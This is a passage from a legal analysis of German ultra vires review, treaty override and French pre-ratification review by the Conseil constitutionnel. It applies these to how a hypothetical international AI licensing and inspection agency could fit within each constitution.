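Some of the complainants agreed with the four and asked the court to enforce its judgment and let them see the secret documents. The court refused on 29 April 2021. *Anträge auf Erlass einer nachträglichen Vollstreckungsanordnung im "PSPP-Verfahren" unstatthaft* (BVerfG, 2021) gives the court's two reasons. An enforcement order can only carry out the original judgment, so objections to what the authorities had done since then required a new case. In any event, the response of the government and the Bundestag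 was not so inadequate that it amounted to doing nothing.

The BVerfG did not decide whether the bank's new reasons were adequate in every respect, and it admitted that the government's dealings with the bank were poorly documented. A finding that a body has exceeded its powers therefore obliges German politicians to take the matter seriously and, in the Bundestag, to debate it in public, but it does not require their efforts to succeed. They can choose whether to sue before the Court of Justice, vote against the measure, seek a treaty amendment or tell German authorities not to apply it.

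In June 2021 the European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Germany because the Federal Constitutional Court had disregarded a ruling of the Court of Justice. The Commission closed the case in December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid a repetition. But a government cannot tell independent judges how to decide, so it could not guarantee that the court would comply in future, and the court never withdrew its claim to the final say.

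### Was the German court itself out of bounds?

Many specialists in European law thought the judgment badly mistaken. Franz Mayer argued that the German ruling itself looked like an ultra vires act, since the EU treaties give the Court of Justice the task of interpreting them. He also warned that if every member state's highest court could decide which EU acts were valid, the rules would soon no longer be common to all members. Mattias Wendel pointed out that ultra vires review uses a hybrid standard, rooted in national constitutional law but reaching far into EU law. He described it as a last resort, meant to keep the balance by being available rather than by regular use.

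Critics also questioned the use of proportionality, because the EU treaties say that conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers and proportionality governs their use. On that reading, a disproportionate bond programme would still be monetary policy, though a bad use of it. The German judges answered that a broadly worded power needs a strict proportionality test to contain it, and they could point out that the Court of Justice had itself applied the test to this question.

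The judgment's defenders included Dieter Grimm, the former judge who had also defended the approach in the Lisbon case. They argued from the member states' position that if national courts gave up ultra vires review altogether, EU institutions could extend their own powers by interpretation, and only another EU institution could stop them. Nees (2022) frames the dispute as whether the constitutional court usurped power or provided a necessary corrective.

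The defenders are right that someone outside an independent body has to check that it stays within its mandate, and that the Court of Justice did so rather lightly in Weiss. But it is hard to call its judgment arbitrary when the German judges themselves conceded that wide discretion combined with a review for manifest errors "may well be in line with traditional case-law" in other fields. A court that applies a familiar standard in the wrong field has made the kind of mistake that the margin of error was meant to cover.

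The court's remedy was more sensible than its accusation. The court asked the central bank only for reasons, which the bank could easily provide, whereas a more ambitious order could have taken Germany out of the programme during a recession. The outcome also suggests that the bank could have avoided most of the trouble by publishing a few pages of reasons in 2015.

### The order of November 2026

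The next case concerned the pandemic programme, which the court had left out of its 2020 judgment. The European Central Bank had started the programme in March 2020, later allowed purchases of up to 1,850 billion euros, and gave itself more freedom over which countries' bonds to buy. A constitutional complaint and a dispute between state organs both challenged the programme as ultra vires. The court dismissed both on 12 November 2026 (Bentzien, 2026, *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB*).

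According to the summary by the Federal Constitutional Court (2026), neither side had argued its case thoroughly enough to be heard. Anyone who alleges an ultra vires act must address the arguments others have made in the dispute. The views of the government and the Bundestag are important here because the constitution makes them primarily responsible for preventing such acts. If they have seriously examined a measure, including whether the EU had the power to take it, a complaint must address their reasoned position.

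The order makes it harder to get a complaint heard, but it does not change the test for a breach, which must still be manifest and structurally significant. It also does not bind the judges to the view of the government or parliament. A well-advised complainant can obtain a published opinion and answer it point by point. That is much easier than meeting the court's requirement in the banana case of 2000, where a complainant had to show that the EU's whole system of protecting a right had declined.

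The rule is awkward, though, because it lets the government and the Bundestag, the bodies accused of inaction, make it harder for the complaint to succeed by writing down why they did nothing. A parliamentary majority that likes a measure has every reason to do so. The rule would be less troubling if the judges looked closely at whether the examination was serious. But they did not object that the finance minister's letter in 2020 came two days after the Governing Council's permission, because they found it plausible that the ministry had been working on the question for weeks.

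For an AI agency, this means that the German government should record its legal view whenever the agency acts in a new area. If the ministry thinks the treaty covers a new rule, it should send the Bundestag its reasons. If it says nothing, a complainant has no official position to rebut.

### Bodies outside the EU

All of these cases concerned the EU, which Germany joined under what is now Article 23. The court has not yet declared an act of an Article 24 organisation ultra vires, but it would very probably claim the power to do so. The court reviews EU acts because an outside body has only the powers that parliament approved, and this holds for any treaty. In the Eurocontrol decision of 1981, the court asked whether an organisation's new tasks still fitted the integration agenda. In the patent cases of 2022, it required the government and the Bundestag to keep watching a body outside the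 EU.

In 2024 the World Health Organization's members amended the International Health Regulations, which set out how states respond to health emergencies, and the Bundestag approved the changes in November 2025. Complainants believed that this would give the organisation and its director-general legislative and executive power over Germany. In BVerfG's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2026), a panel of the court refused on 27 March to hear the case because they had not shown that an unconstitutional transfer had taken place. The judges were not asked to decide whether the organisation might one day exceed its powers. Opponents of an AI agency that only collects reports would probably also fail to show an unconstitutional transfer.

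It is less clear whether the Honeywell conditions would protect an Article 24 body. The German court justifies its restraint by the constitution's openness to European integration and by the Court of Justice's role in keeping EU law uniform. An AI agency might have no comparable court. The German judges would then have no other court to hear first or to allow a margin of error, so they might interpret the treaty themselves and find a breach more readily. On the other hand, the Basic Law is also open to international cooperation in general, and the judges know even less about AI training than about monetary policy. They would probably still require a manifest breach but examine the agency's reading of its own mandate more closely.

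The International Court of Justice could help in some cases, because UN bodies can ask it for an advisory opinion. In 1996 it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because that was outside the organisation's field. But the refusal came almost three years after the request.

A better solution is to give the agency's own tribunal authority over disputes about the mandate. The treaty should let national courts refer questions to the tribunal while a case is pending, as they can with the Court of Justice, and should set a short deadline for the answer. The reference on the bond programme took almost 17 months, and a disputed AI rule could be obsolete by then. The treaty should also specify how strictly the tribunal reviews each kind of question. The tribunal can defer to the agency's technical judgment on whether a model is dangerous,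 but it should decide for itself whether the treaty covers the measure. The German judges objected in 2020 because, in their view, the Court of Justice had left both questions largely to the bank.

If the German court found that the agency had exceeded its powers, German officials could no longer enforce the measure. The other members might well regard this as a breach of the treaty, as the Commission did in 2021. The agency would therefore benefit from a simple procedure for reconsidering a disputed measure and publishing new reasons within, say, three months.

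### Reasons that outsiders can check

Suppose the example agency may license any "training run of more than 10^26 operations", and developers start splitting large runs into smaller ones to avoid it. The agency responds with a rule that counts related runs together. A company objects that this extends the treaty to runs it does not cover. If the agency replies only that its experts consider the rule necessary for safety, it repeats the central bank's mistake. A better statement of reasons, with invented figures, might contain the following:

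1. The treaty covers "a training run". The agency treats several runs as one if each continues from the model that the previous one produced. The threshold stays at 10^26.
2. Last year five developers split runs that together exceeded the threshold, and two of the resulting models failed safety tests.
3. A duty to report split runs would be milder, but the agency would often learn of a dangerous model only after it existed.
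4. About 20 more companies will need a licence, which will cost each of them some €300,000 and a delay of two months. University groups that build on published models would suffer most.
5. The agency therefore exempts anyone who adds less than 10^24 operations to a published model. For the other companies, it considers the delay acceptable because the failed models could have helped with attacks on power grids.
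6. The agency will review the rule after a year and publish what it has cost.

The first point shows where the power comes from, and the next two deal with whether the rule works and whether a milder one would be enough. The fourth matters most in light of the 2020 judgment, because it covers effects outside the agency's field. Just as the central bank had no mandate for house prices, the agency has none for competition or university policy, but it still has to consider how it affects them. The fifth point lets a court see that the agency struck a balance, even though a company may disagree with it.

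A short explanation is enough for a routine decision about one company, so the agency would not need to cover all six points for every licence. A general rule needs a fuller explanation, and a rule that stays in force for years needs fresh reasons as its effects build up. The agency should write down its reasons when it makes each decision. The central bank apparently had many of the considerations in internal papers, but neither the complainants nor the judges could see them.

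Some reasons have to stay secret for a while. The central bank did not disclose how long it waited before buying a newly issued bond, because traders could have exploited the information. The German judges accepted this secrecy before the purchases but not afterwards, since old data would reveal little and courts needed it to check whether the bank had followed its own rule. They also refused to accept the bank's internal risk committee as a substitute for outside review. An AI agency could likewise keep the questions in a safety test secret while it is using them and release them once it has replaced the test. If a question would still help someone build a weapon, the tribunal should see it even if the public cannot.

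Version A of the example agency could hardly commit a structurally significant breach as long as it only published findings. Version B would risk one if its inspectors regularly demanded material that the treaty does not mention, such as unpublished research. Version C is the most exposed, so it should have a tribunal that fully reviews whether the agency has stayed within its mandate, and a duty to publish reasons for every general rule.

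## Making the commitment last: later German statutes that contradict a treaty

Even if an AI agency stays within its mandate, a new majority in the Bundestag might think that its inspections harm German companies and pass a statute exempting those companies, although Germany has promised the other members to allow inspections. German lawyers use the English term "treaty override" for such a statute. On 15 December 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court held, in a tax case, that the constitution generally permits such statutes.

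### A salary earned in Turkey

In 1985 Germany and Turkey concluded a treaty to prevent people from paying tax twice on the same income. If someone living in Germany earned a salary for work in Turkey, Germany would not tax that salary, but could count it when setting the tax rate for the person's other income. The Bundestag approved the treaty in 1989.

Under treaties like this one, some employees paid no tax in either country, because they did not declare their income where they had worked and the foreign authorities often found out too late to collect the tax. The German legislature was thinking especially of pilots, sailors and haulage drivers. From 2004 it therefore granted the exemption only to employees who could show that they had paid the foreign tax or that the other state had waived it. The new rule applied "irrespective of such treaty".

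A married couple did not provide this proof for the husband's work in Turkey in 2004, so the tax office taxed his whole salary. They sued, and the case reached the Federal Finance Court, Germany's highest tax court. It had long accepted overrides, but in January 2012 it changed its mind and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to rule on the statute. The Finance Court argued that Germany had given up its right to tax this income and needed a special justification for breaking that promise.

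### Why the later statute prevails

In *2 BvL 1/12* (2015), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute. Its reasoning starts with the rank of treaties in German law. Article 25 of the Basic Law places the general rules of international law, such as customary law, above statutes. An ordinary treaty under Article 59(2) ranks only as high as the federal statute that approves it. When two statutes of equal rank conflict, the later one normally prevails.

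The duty to keep treaties is a general rule of international law, so the Finance Court's supporters could argue that Article 25 indirectly protects every treaty. The Constitutional Court rejected this argument. The duty binds Germany towards its treaty partner but does not turn each clause of a tax treaty into a general rule that outranks German statutes.

The judges let the later statute prevail because power in a democracy is temporary, and voters must be able to elect a majority that changes what its predecessors decided. Under Article 20(3), only the constitution binds the legislature, whereas officials and judges must also follow ordinary statutes. The Bundestag cannot withdraw from a treaty itself, because the constitution leaves that step to the executive. If it had to respect the treaty in all its later statutes, it could never reverse its earlier decision without the executive's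 help.

The Finance Court had also relied on the constitution's openness to international law, an unwritten principle that the Constitutional Court derives from several articles. In a 2004 order, the Constitutional Court had said that this principle obliges German authorities to comply with international law and to avoid violations where possible. In 2015 it explained that the principle mainly guides interpretation. If a statute can reasonably be read in two ways, German courts should generally choose the reading that keeps Germany's promises. They should also assume that parliament did not intend a breach unless it clearly said so. But the words "irrespective of such treaty" made parliament's intent clear, and the principle does not allow a court to strike down a clear statute. The judges also would not use the rule of law, an even broader principle, to give treaties a rank that the constitution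 denies them.

The court never decided whether the German statute broke the treaty with Turkey. The government had argued that every tax treaty contains an unwritten exception for abuse, but on the court's reasoning the statute was constitutional with or without such an exception.

### A breach abroad, a valid statute at home

The ruling left Germany's obligations to Turkey in place, but international law lets each state decide which rule its own courts apply. A German judge may therefore have to apply a statute that puts Germany in breach of a treaty.

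The Federal Constitutional Court's *Treaty overrides by national statutory law are permissible under the Constitution* (2016) summarises how the other state can respond. After a minor breach, that state can demand that Germany comply or, failing that, pay compensation, and it can withdraw if the treaty allows it. After a serious breach, meaning one that violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, it may end or suspend the treaty even if the text contains no right to withdraw.

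Exempting German laboratories from an inspection treaty would probably meet that description. The law of treaties has a further rule for treaties with many parties, which suits arms control and could suit AI. If one state's serious breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend the treaty as it applies to itself. One German statute could therefore give China or the United States a lawful reason to stop inspections of their own laboratories.

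### "A scandalous blank cheque"

Justice Doris König dissented. She thought the majority was repeating a view from 1957 that no longer suited a world in which treaties govern so many subjects. She believed the Bundestag keeps the power to override a treaty but must first weigh democracy against the rule of law. In her view, a court should consider how important and urgent the new rule is, whom it affects, the consequences of the breach, and whether Germany could have ended its obligation lawfully within a reasonable time.

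In this case, König found that Germany could have withdrawn in 2003 or 2004 and negotiated a better treaty, because either country could withdraw by giving notice in the first half of a year. Germany gave notice in July 2009, and a 2011 treaty allowed it to tax income that neither country had taxed. The Bundestag could not give notice itself, but it could have asked the government to do so. Only a refusal or an unreasonable delay would have justified an override.

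Giegerich (2016), in *Völkerrechtsfreundlichkeit “light”*, goes further and calls the order a scandalous blank cheque for breaking most treaties. He also objects that the 1957 precedent was a poor basis for it. That case concerned whether Lower Saxony's 1954 school law had to respect a treaty that Hitler's government had concluded with the Vatican in 1933, and that no democratic parliament had approved. In the 2015 case, by contrast, the federal legislature had departed from a treaty it had itself approved. Giegerich thinks parliament approves treaties by statute to ensure that Germany keeps them, so the form of approval should not make them easier to break.

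Pracht makes a more moderate criticism in *Verdeckter rückwirkender Treaty Override*. He accepts that parliament must be able to reverse its decisions and does not think the rule of law binds it to its own statutes. But he points out that a later statute does not always prevail over an earlier one. The act that sets out Germany's budgetary principles, for instance, takes precedence over other federal statutes because the constitution gives it a special role. Pracht would give treaties limited protection of this kind and allow an override only as a last resort, after parliament has pressed the government to renegotiate or withdraw, if necessary by threatening to replace the chancellor.

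In *Die Bindungswirkung völkerrechtlicher Verträge im Lichte des Grundgesetzes*, Paul (2023) proposes to resolve the conflict through procedure. He sets out what German institutions must do before and after a statute overrides a treaty, and distinguishes government bills from those introduced by members of the Bundestag.

The majority has the better argument from the text, since the constitution expressly ranks customary rules above statutes and contains no similar rule for treaties. But the majority understates the Bundestag's power, because a parliament that chooses the chancellor can usually persuade the government to give notice of withdrawal. The majority's best reply is that withdrawing may do more damage than a limited breach, because it normally ends the whole treaty. Without the tax treaty, employees would have risked being taxed twice. A Bundestag that objected to one kind of AI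 inspection might not want to leave the agency altogether.

Two later referrals could have led the court to reconsider, but both failed on procedural grounds in 2025. One concerned a 2008 rule that applied to tax cases as far back as 2000. The legislature said it was only clarifying the words "business profits" in Germany's tax treaties, but Pracht regards the rule as a hidden override and thinks its retroactive effect made it unconstitutional. The legislature could use the same technique on an AI treaty by "clarifying" that the word "laboratory" excludes companies that train models only for their own use.

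### Does the rule reach transferred powers?

The tax treaty gave no outside body any power in Germany. In its 2015 order, the Federal Constitutional Court limited its rule on the rank of treaties to those not covered by a more specific provision, such as Articles 23 to 25. The court added that when parliament transfers sovereign powers to an international organisation, it may also give that organisation's law precedence over German law.

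German courts already treat EU law this way. They do not apply a German statute in a case where it contradicts EU law, even if the statute is newer. The constitutional court supported its remark on precedence with the two *Solange* orders, which both concerned Article 24. Parliament can therefore probably order the same precedence for a worldwide agency. But the court made the remark in passing, and it has not had to decide whether a later German statute could override such an agency's decision.

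On one reading, the agency's decisions prevail for as long as Germany remains a member. The court supported this reading in the 2020 patent case when it remarked that a later parliament cannot easily take back a transferred power on its own. If an ordinary statute could override the agency, parliament could take the power back fairly easily.

The other reading extends the 2015 rule to transferred powers. A transfer under Article 24 needs only a simple majority, and it would be odd if one simple majority could bind the next. The court said only that parliament "may" order precedence, so perhaps parliament may also withdraw the order. The 2020 remark concerned Article 23 and may mean only that the other states would still hold Germany to the treaty.

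The first reading seems more convincing because it leaves a democratic way out. In its Maastricht and Lisbon judgments, the court relied on Germany's ability to leave the EU, and a new majority could similarly withdraw Germany from the agency. But it is uncertain what would happen if the Bundestag openly repealed the act of approval while Germany was still a member. *Unmittelbare Anwendbarkeit von völkerrechtlichen Verträgen und Völkergewohnheitsrecht* (Dederer 2023) compares the order that gives international law effect in Germany to a bridge whose capacity the constitution determines. Article 24 lets the bridge carry more than Article 59(2) does, but that does not settle whether parliament may revoke the order before Germany leaves.

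König and Pracht developed their tests for ordinary treaties. Their reasons for preferring withdrawal from a treaty to breaching it would apply at least as strongly to a treaty that transfers sovereign powers, but neither test determines which law takes precedence.

### A Bundestag that exempts German laboratories

Suppose a future Bundestag passes this rule: "Irrespective of the AI treaty, companies based in Germany need not admit the agency's inspectors." A laboratory in Munich then refuses an inspection. A German court's response would depend on how the inspection system works and which view of the law the court follows.

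If German officials order inspections under a German statute, the treaty is an ordinary one and the 2015 rule applies. The court would annul an order to open the laboratory because the later statute has removed the order's legal basis.

If the agency's own notice binds the laboratory, the two readings lead to opposite results. Under the first reading, provided the act of approval orders precedence, the court would not apply the exemption and the laboratory would have to admit the inspectors. The exemption would stay on the statute book and could take full effect once Germany had left the agency. Under the second, the court would apply the exemption, and German police could not help the inspectors enter.

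Under König's approach, the Constitutional Court would examine why the Bundestag acted. If Germany could have left the treaty with a year's notice and the exemption only saved companies money, the Court would probably declare the exemption void. It might decide differently if inspectors had just leaked a model to criminals and the Bundestag needed to stop further visits immediately.

Even if the Bundestag may override the treaty, a company could still challenge the later statute for treating it unequally. In the Turkish case, the court also asked why employees had to prove they had paid foreign tax when businesses did not. It accepted the explanation that employees could abuse the exemption more easily. If a company still had to admit inspectors while its German competitors were exempt, it could demand a similar explanation, as long as it could invoke German basic rights. A wish to favour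 domestic companies would be a weaker reason than a difference in risk.

### What the treaty could provide in response

The treaty could require members to give the agency's binding decisions precedence over their own statutes, and the German act approving the treaty should then state this precedence expressly. Such a clause would achieve little in German courts if the treaty transferred no powers. Germany's general tax code already states that tax treaties take precedence over tax statutes, but the Constitutional Court held that one ordinary statute cannot raise the rank of another.

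A precedence clause can still help a treaty's other parties by giving them a specific breach to complain about if a government proposes a conflicting law. In 2020 the British government introduced a bill that would have applied "notwithstanding any relevant international or domestic law" that contradicted it. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the EU objected that the bill would clearly breach several articles of the Brexit withdrawal agreement, including Article 4, which requires Britain to let its courts set aside conflicting domestic law. The government dropped the disputed clauses that December, after the two sides agreed on how to apply their arrangements for Northern Ireland.

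A right to withdraw with, say, twelve months' notice would give a dissatisfied majority a lawful alternative to overriding the treaty. It would make an override harder to justify under König's test and answer French objections to treaties that states cannot leave. A much shorter period could defeat the treaty's purpose, because a state could give notice and start a forbidden training run a few weeks later.

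The treaty could also set out a graduated response to a statute that contradicts it. It might require a government to notify the agency before its parliament votes, so that the members can look for a narrower solution. If the statute passes anyway, that state could lose its vote and its access to shared computing centres until it complies. These measures would not change what a German court does, but they would give a state more to lose by overriding the treaty and give the other members an alternative to abandoning it entirely.

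A later Bundestag could therefore release German companies from version A's reporting duties by an ordinary statute, and from version B's inspections if these depend on German orders. Version C's licensing decisions would probably prevail over a later statute for as long as Germany remained a member, provided the act of approval gave them precedence. The same is probably true of version B's inspections if the agency orders them itself. However, the court has not settled whether such decisions and orders prevail over a later statute.

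## Review in France before ratification: the essential conditions of national sovereignty

The French parliament could not exempt French laboratories from an AI treaty by passing an ordinary statute. Article 55 of the 1958 constitution ranks ratified treaties above statutes, as long as the other parties apply them too, and French courts set aside even a newer statute that contradicts a treaty. Because a treaty is so hard to escape once it is in force, the main check comes before ratification, when France compares the treaty with its constitution. If the two conflict, France must amend the constitution or stay out of the treaty.

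### Who can refer a treaty, and what an amendment takes

Under Article 54, the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) reviews a treaty at the request of the President, the Prime Minister, the president of either chamber of parliament, 60 deputies or 60 senators. They can refer it from the time France signs it until parliament authorises ratification, according to the Council's *Decision no. 92-312 DC of 2 September 1992*. Sixty deputies are about a tenth of the National Assembly, so the opposition can often start a review, but voters and companies cannot. If nobody refers the treaty, France can ratify it without review under Article 54.

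The procedure is usually quick. The Council ruled on the Lisbon Treaty in one week and on the statute of the International Criminal Court in four, though it took five months to rule on a trade agreement with Canada. By comparison, the first German ruling on the Unified Patent Court took almost three years.

If the Council finds a conflict, parliament can authorise ratification only after a constitutional amendment. Both chambers must first pass the same text, so a majority in either one can block it. The voters must then approve the amendment in a referendum. For a government bill, the President can replace the referendum with a joint session of parliament, the Congress, where the amendment needs three fifths of the votes cast. The National Assembly has 577 seats and the Senate 348, so if all 925 members vote, the amendment needs 555 votes.

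However, amending the constitution can resolve almost any conflict with a treaty. The French constitution protects only the republican form of government from amendment, far less than Germany's Article 79(3) does. The French review therefore rarely prevents France from joining an international body and mostly decides how it may join.

### How the test developed

France must amend its constitution before ratifying a treaty that contains a clause contrary to the constitution, calls constitutional rights into question, or infringes "the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty". The last ground is the hardest to apply because the constitution does not mention such conditions. The Constitutional Council derived them from the rule that national sovereignty belongs to the people and from the 1946 constitution's preamble, which is still in force. In the preamble, France consents,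 subject to reciprocity, to the limits on its sovereignty that are necessary for peace.

The Council's first attempts at a test were not very successful. In 1976, when it reviewed direct elections to the European assembly, it distinguished permitted "limitations" of sovereignty from forbidden "transfers", a distinction it later abandoned. In 1985 it approved a European protocol against the death penalty, finding it compatible with the state's duty to protect the institutions of the Republic, the continuity of the nation's life and citizens' rights. Scholars read these three elements as a definition of national sovereignty, but *The Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on 'Limitations of Sovereignty'* (2021) points out that the minutes of the Council's deliberations show no real intention to define it.

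The modern test dates from the review of the Maastricht Treaty. In the Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 92-308 DC of 9 April 1992* (1992), France could in principle join a permanent international organisation with decision-making powers, provided the commitments were reciprocal. Three parts of the treaty nevertheless required an amendment:

- **Municipal elections.** The treaty let citizens of other member states vote and stand in them. Municipal councillors influence who sits in the Senate, which exercises national sovereignty, so the constitution reserved these elections for French citizens.
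- **The single currency.** It would deprive France of its own powers over money and exchange rates, a matter the Council considered vital to sovereignty.
- **Visas.** From 1996 a majority of governments could decide which foreigners needed one, even if France voted against.

The Council accepted the rule that decisions on visas had to be unanimous until 1996. It also accepted an emergency exception that let a majority require visas for up to six months, because such measures were urgent and temporary. This gives some support to an AI treaty that would let a majority provisionally add a dangerous technology for 90 days.

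The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2007-560 DC du 20 décembre 2007* on the Lisbon Treaty shows that voting rules can determine whether a treaty requires a constitutional amendment. In matters inherent in national sovereignty, such as border control and criminal justice, an amendment was necessary wherever majority voting replaced unanimity, because France lost its power to oppose a decision. An amendment was also necessary where the European Parliament gained a power of decision in these matters, because the Parliament does not derive from French national sovereignty. The planned European prosecutor, who would bring cases before French courts, required an amendment too.

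The Council also objected to the treaty's bridging clauses, for which the German court later required parliament's approval. France would have to agree to each switch to majority voting, but there would be no new ratification for the Council to review. The Council did accept a simplified procedure for amending EU policies, because each state had to approve the result under its own constitutional rules, which in France means passing a statute. An AI treaty could require the same kind of approval before the agency receives new powers.

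### Two treaties that needed no amendment

In 2012 France signed a European budget treaty that limited structural deficits (those adjusted for the economic cycle) to 0.5 per cent of national output in most cases. Members could put the limit into national law through "binding and permanent" provisions, preferably in their constitutions, or guarantee compliance another way. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Traité sur la stabilité, la coordination et la gouvernance* (2012) held that only the first option required France to amend its constitution. Reuters' *French court hands Hollande victory with EU pact ruling* (2012) reported that the government could instead use a "super-law" that needed only a simple majority. An AI treaty that prescribes a result but lets each country choose the legal means could also spare France an amendment.

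The treaty also required members to tell the EU in advance how much debt they planned to issue. The Council said in one sentence that this requirement created only a duty to inform.

Five years later, more than 60 deputies referred the EU's trade agreement with Canada to the Constitutional Council. The agreement set up a joint committee whose decisions bind the parties, and a tribunal where Canadian investors could sue France. The Council accepted both in *Decision no. 2017-749 DC of 31 July 2017* (2017). The committee could decide only by mutual consent, and where a decision fell within the member states' powers, they had to agree on a common position first. The tribunal could award damages or order the return of property, but it could not annul a French measure or forbid its application.

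The EU and its member states signed the agreement together, and the Council applied the full test only to the parts outside the EU's exclusive powers. It checked the rest only for conflicts with France's constitutional identity, a much narrower standard. If the EU joined an AI agency and had exclusive power over part of the treaty, perhaps because that part affected the AI Act, France would be less likely to need a constitutional amendment for that part.

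*The Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on 'Limitations of Sovereignty'* calls the Council's choices rather arbitrary, because the Council has never said what makes a matter inherent in sovereignty. The criticism is fair, because its list of such matters includes currency, borders and criminal justice, and nobody can deduce from that whether AI belongs there. But the chapter finds the Council more consistent about the conditions under which France commits itself, so negotiators can plan for those. A treaty has a better chance of passing review if France keeps some freedom of action and the Council can examine any later step that goes further.

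### A prosecutor on French soil

The decision closest to international AI inspections concerns criminal law. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court in The Hague to try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. President Jacques Chirac and Prime Minister Lionel Jospin jointly referred the Statute to the Council on 24 December 1998, and the Council ruled on 22 January 1999.

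The Conseil constitutionnel's *Traité portant statut de la Cour pénale internationale* (1999) found three conflicts. The statute ignored the special rules that protect the French President, ministers and members of parliament from ordinary prosecution. It could also force France to hand over someone whose crime was covered by a French amnesty or was too old to prosecute under French law. The third conflict was about how the international prosecutor could gather evidence, and here the Council treated three situations differently:

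1. Normally, the prosecutor asks France for help. French authorities question the witness or search the building under French procedure. France can refuse to disclose material that affects national security, and can sometimes postpone its help. The Council accepted this.
2. If no French authority is available to carry out a request, the international judges can authorise the prosecutor to investigate without French cooperation. The Council accepted this too.
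3. Even when the French authorities are working normally, the prosecutor can take certain steps without them, such as interviewing a witness or inspecting a public place. The Council held that this infringed the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

The English translation of the Conseil constitutionnel's *98-408 DC* (1999) on the University of Texas website mistranslates the third power as applying "even where the national legal system is unavailable". In the French text, the power applies even outside that case, which is why the Conseil objected to it.

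The powers at issue were quite modest. The prosecutor had to consult the state first and could not force entry or compel anyone to talk. The Council still found a conflict "in the absence of special circumstances", because the competent French judicial authorities would not be present. It did not explain which circumstances might change the result.

The Council more readily accepted that the international court could take over a case if France was shielding a suspect or if the French justice system had collapsed. It reasoned that a state must carry out its treaties in good faith, and that the statute defined these circumstances exhaustively and objectively. An AI treaty could likewise leave decisions to a French regulator and let the agency step in only if the regulator was protecting a company or could not act.

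France resolved all three conflicts by adding Article 53-2 to its constitution on 8 July 1999. The article says that the Republic may recognise the court's jurisdiction under the conditions of the treaty signed on 18 July 1998. Parliament could approve an AI agency with an equally short amendment. But a clause that names a particular treaty probably covers only the powers in that treaty, so a later agreement that turned the agency from an inspectorate into a licensing body could need another amendment.

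### Inspectors with and without an escort

An AI inspector who questions engineers in a Paris laboratory without a French official present does much the same as the prosecutor in the third situation. A laboratory is less open to outsiders than a public place, so if the company has to admit the inspector, the 1999 decision should apply at least as strongly.

There are two arguments against applying this precedent to an international AI agency. First, criminal justice is a classic task of the state, whereas counting chips looks more like checking whether a factory meets technical standards. This distinction is more persuasive for a voluntary visit than for an inspection that could lead to sanctions. Second, European Commission officials already inspect companies in France in competition cases, and this isn't generally seen as a threat to national sovereignty. But the Commission's powers rest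 on EU treaties that the constitution specifically accommodates, and a worldwide agency would have no such basis. A careful government would assume that the precedent applies to both kinds of visit.

The French decision depends on whether the national authorities are present during inspections, whereas the German test depends mainly on whether the inspectors can act against those authorities' will.

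| Arrangement | Likely result in France | Likely result in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| National officials order and lead the inspection, and agency experts accompany them | No amendment | No transfer of sovereign powers |
| The agency orders the inspection, and a national escort attends but cannot object | Uncertain | Transfer |
| Agency inspectors visit alone with the company's consent | Amendment probably necessary | Probably no transfer |
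| Agency inspectors enter alone on the agency's authority | Amendment | Transfer |

The second arrangement is uncertain in France because the Council never said that an escort was enough. In the system it approved, French authorities carried out the measures themselves under French law. An escort who only watches would probably satisfy the Council if the company let the inspectors in voluntarily. If the inspectors could enter by force, a French official should have to order the entry.

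Escorts are familiar in arms control, and French law already provides for them when international inspectors check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a government could delay an inspection by sending nobody. The treaty could require an escort within, say, six hours and treat a failure to send one as a breach. Letting inspectors go in alone after the deadline would be constitutionally riskier. The Council accepted unaccompanied investigation where no competent authority was available, and a late escort does not mean that none is available. If France deliberately withheld escorts, the agency's supporters could cite the Council's remarks about good faith, but those remarks concerned the right to try a case, not the right to enter a building.

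### The right to leave

In October 2005 the Council reviewed two treaties against the death penalty, which France had abolished in 1981. It approved a European protocol but not a protocol to the UN's covenant on civil and political rights. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower chamber of parliament, the Council did not approve the UN protocol because states cannot withdraw from it. France had no wish to bring back executions, so the only problem was that the commitment was permanent.

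France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, had already warned the government in July 2004 that the UN protocol would require a constitutional amendment, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. In February 2007, Parliament adopted an amendment under which nobody may be sentenced to death.

In its decision on the Canadian agreement, the Council repeated that France may not commit itself irrevocably in a field inherent in national sovereignty without amending its constitution. The agreement passed because either side could end it with 180 days' notice, although its protection for existing investments would continue for another 20 years. The Council added that the agreement did not concern such a field, so it is unclear whether the Council would let a security treaty bind France for so long after termination.

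A right to leave weakens an AI treaty's ban on dangerous training, but the treaty could still require a departing state to keep the agency's secrets and let the agency finish inspections already under way. Requiring France to admit inspectors for 20 years after it left would be much harder to defend without a constitutional amendment.

### France's constitutional identity

The narrower standard the Council used for parts of the Canadian agreement comes from a 2006 decision on a copyright law. The Council normally does not conduct a full constitutional review of French statutes that carry out EU directives, because the constitution commits France to the EU. It made an exception for any rule or principle "inherent in the constitutional identity of France". Revue Politique notes that the Council then did not identify one for about fifteen years.

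The Constitutional Council first recognised a principle as part of France's constitutional identity in a case brought by Air France. French law, following EU rules, requires airlines to take back passengers whom the border police have refused entry. The airline objected that this made it do the work of the police. The Council agreed that the state may not delegate to private persons general police powers that involve the use of public force, and held that this ban is part of France's constitutional identity. Carpentier, in *D'une décision Société Air France l'autre*, traces the ban to Article 12 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which requires a public force that serves everyone. But Air France lost, because it only had to transport the passengers, while guarding or restraining them remained the job of the police.

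This ban could matter if an AI agency relied on private companies to test models or audit data centres. They could probably run tests and write reports, but they should not have the power to force a door or seize computers. The ban would apply to a worldwide treaty directly, as part of the constitution. If the EU imposed the same system through a directive, the ban would apply as part of France's constitutional identity.

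Constitutional identity gives less protection in France than in Germany, because the Constitutional Council allows an exception where those who amend the constitution have consented. French judges have also declined to copy Germany's ultra vires review. In April 2021, in a case about stored telephone and internet data, the Conseil d'État refused the government's request to check whether the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In France, an AI agency would therefore face its main constitutional test before it began work.

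### Would licences require an amendment?

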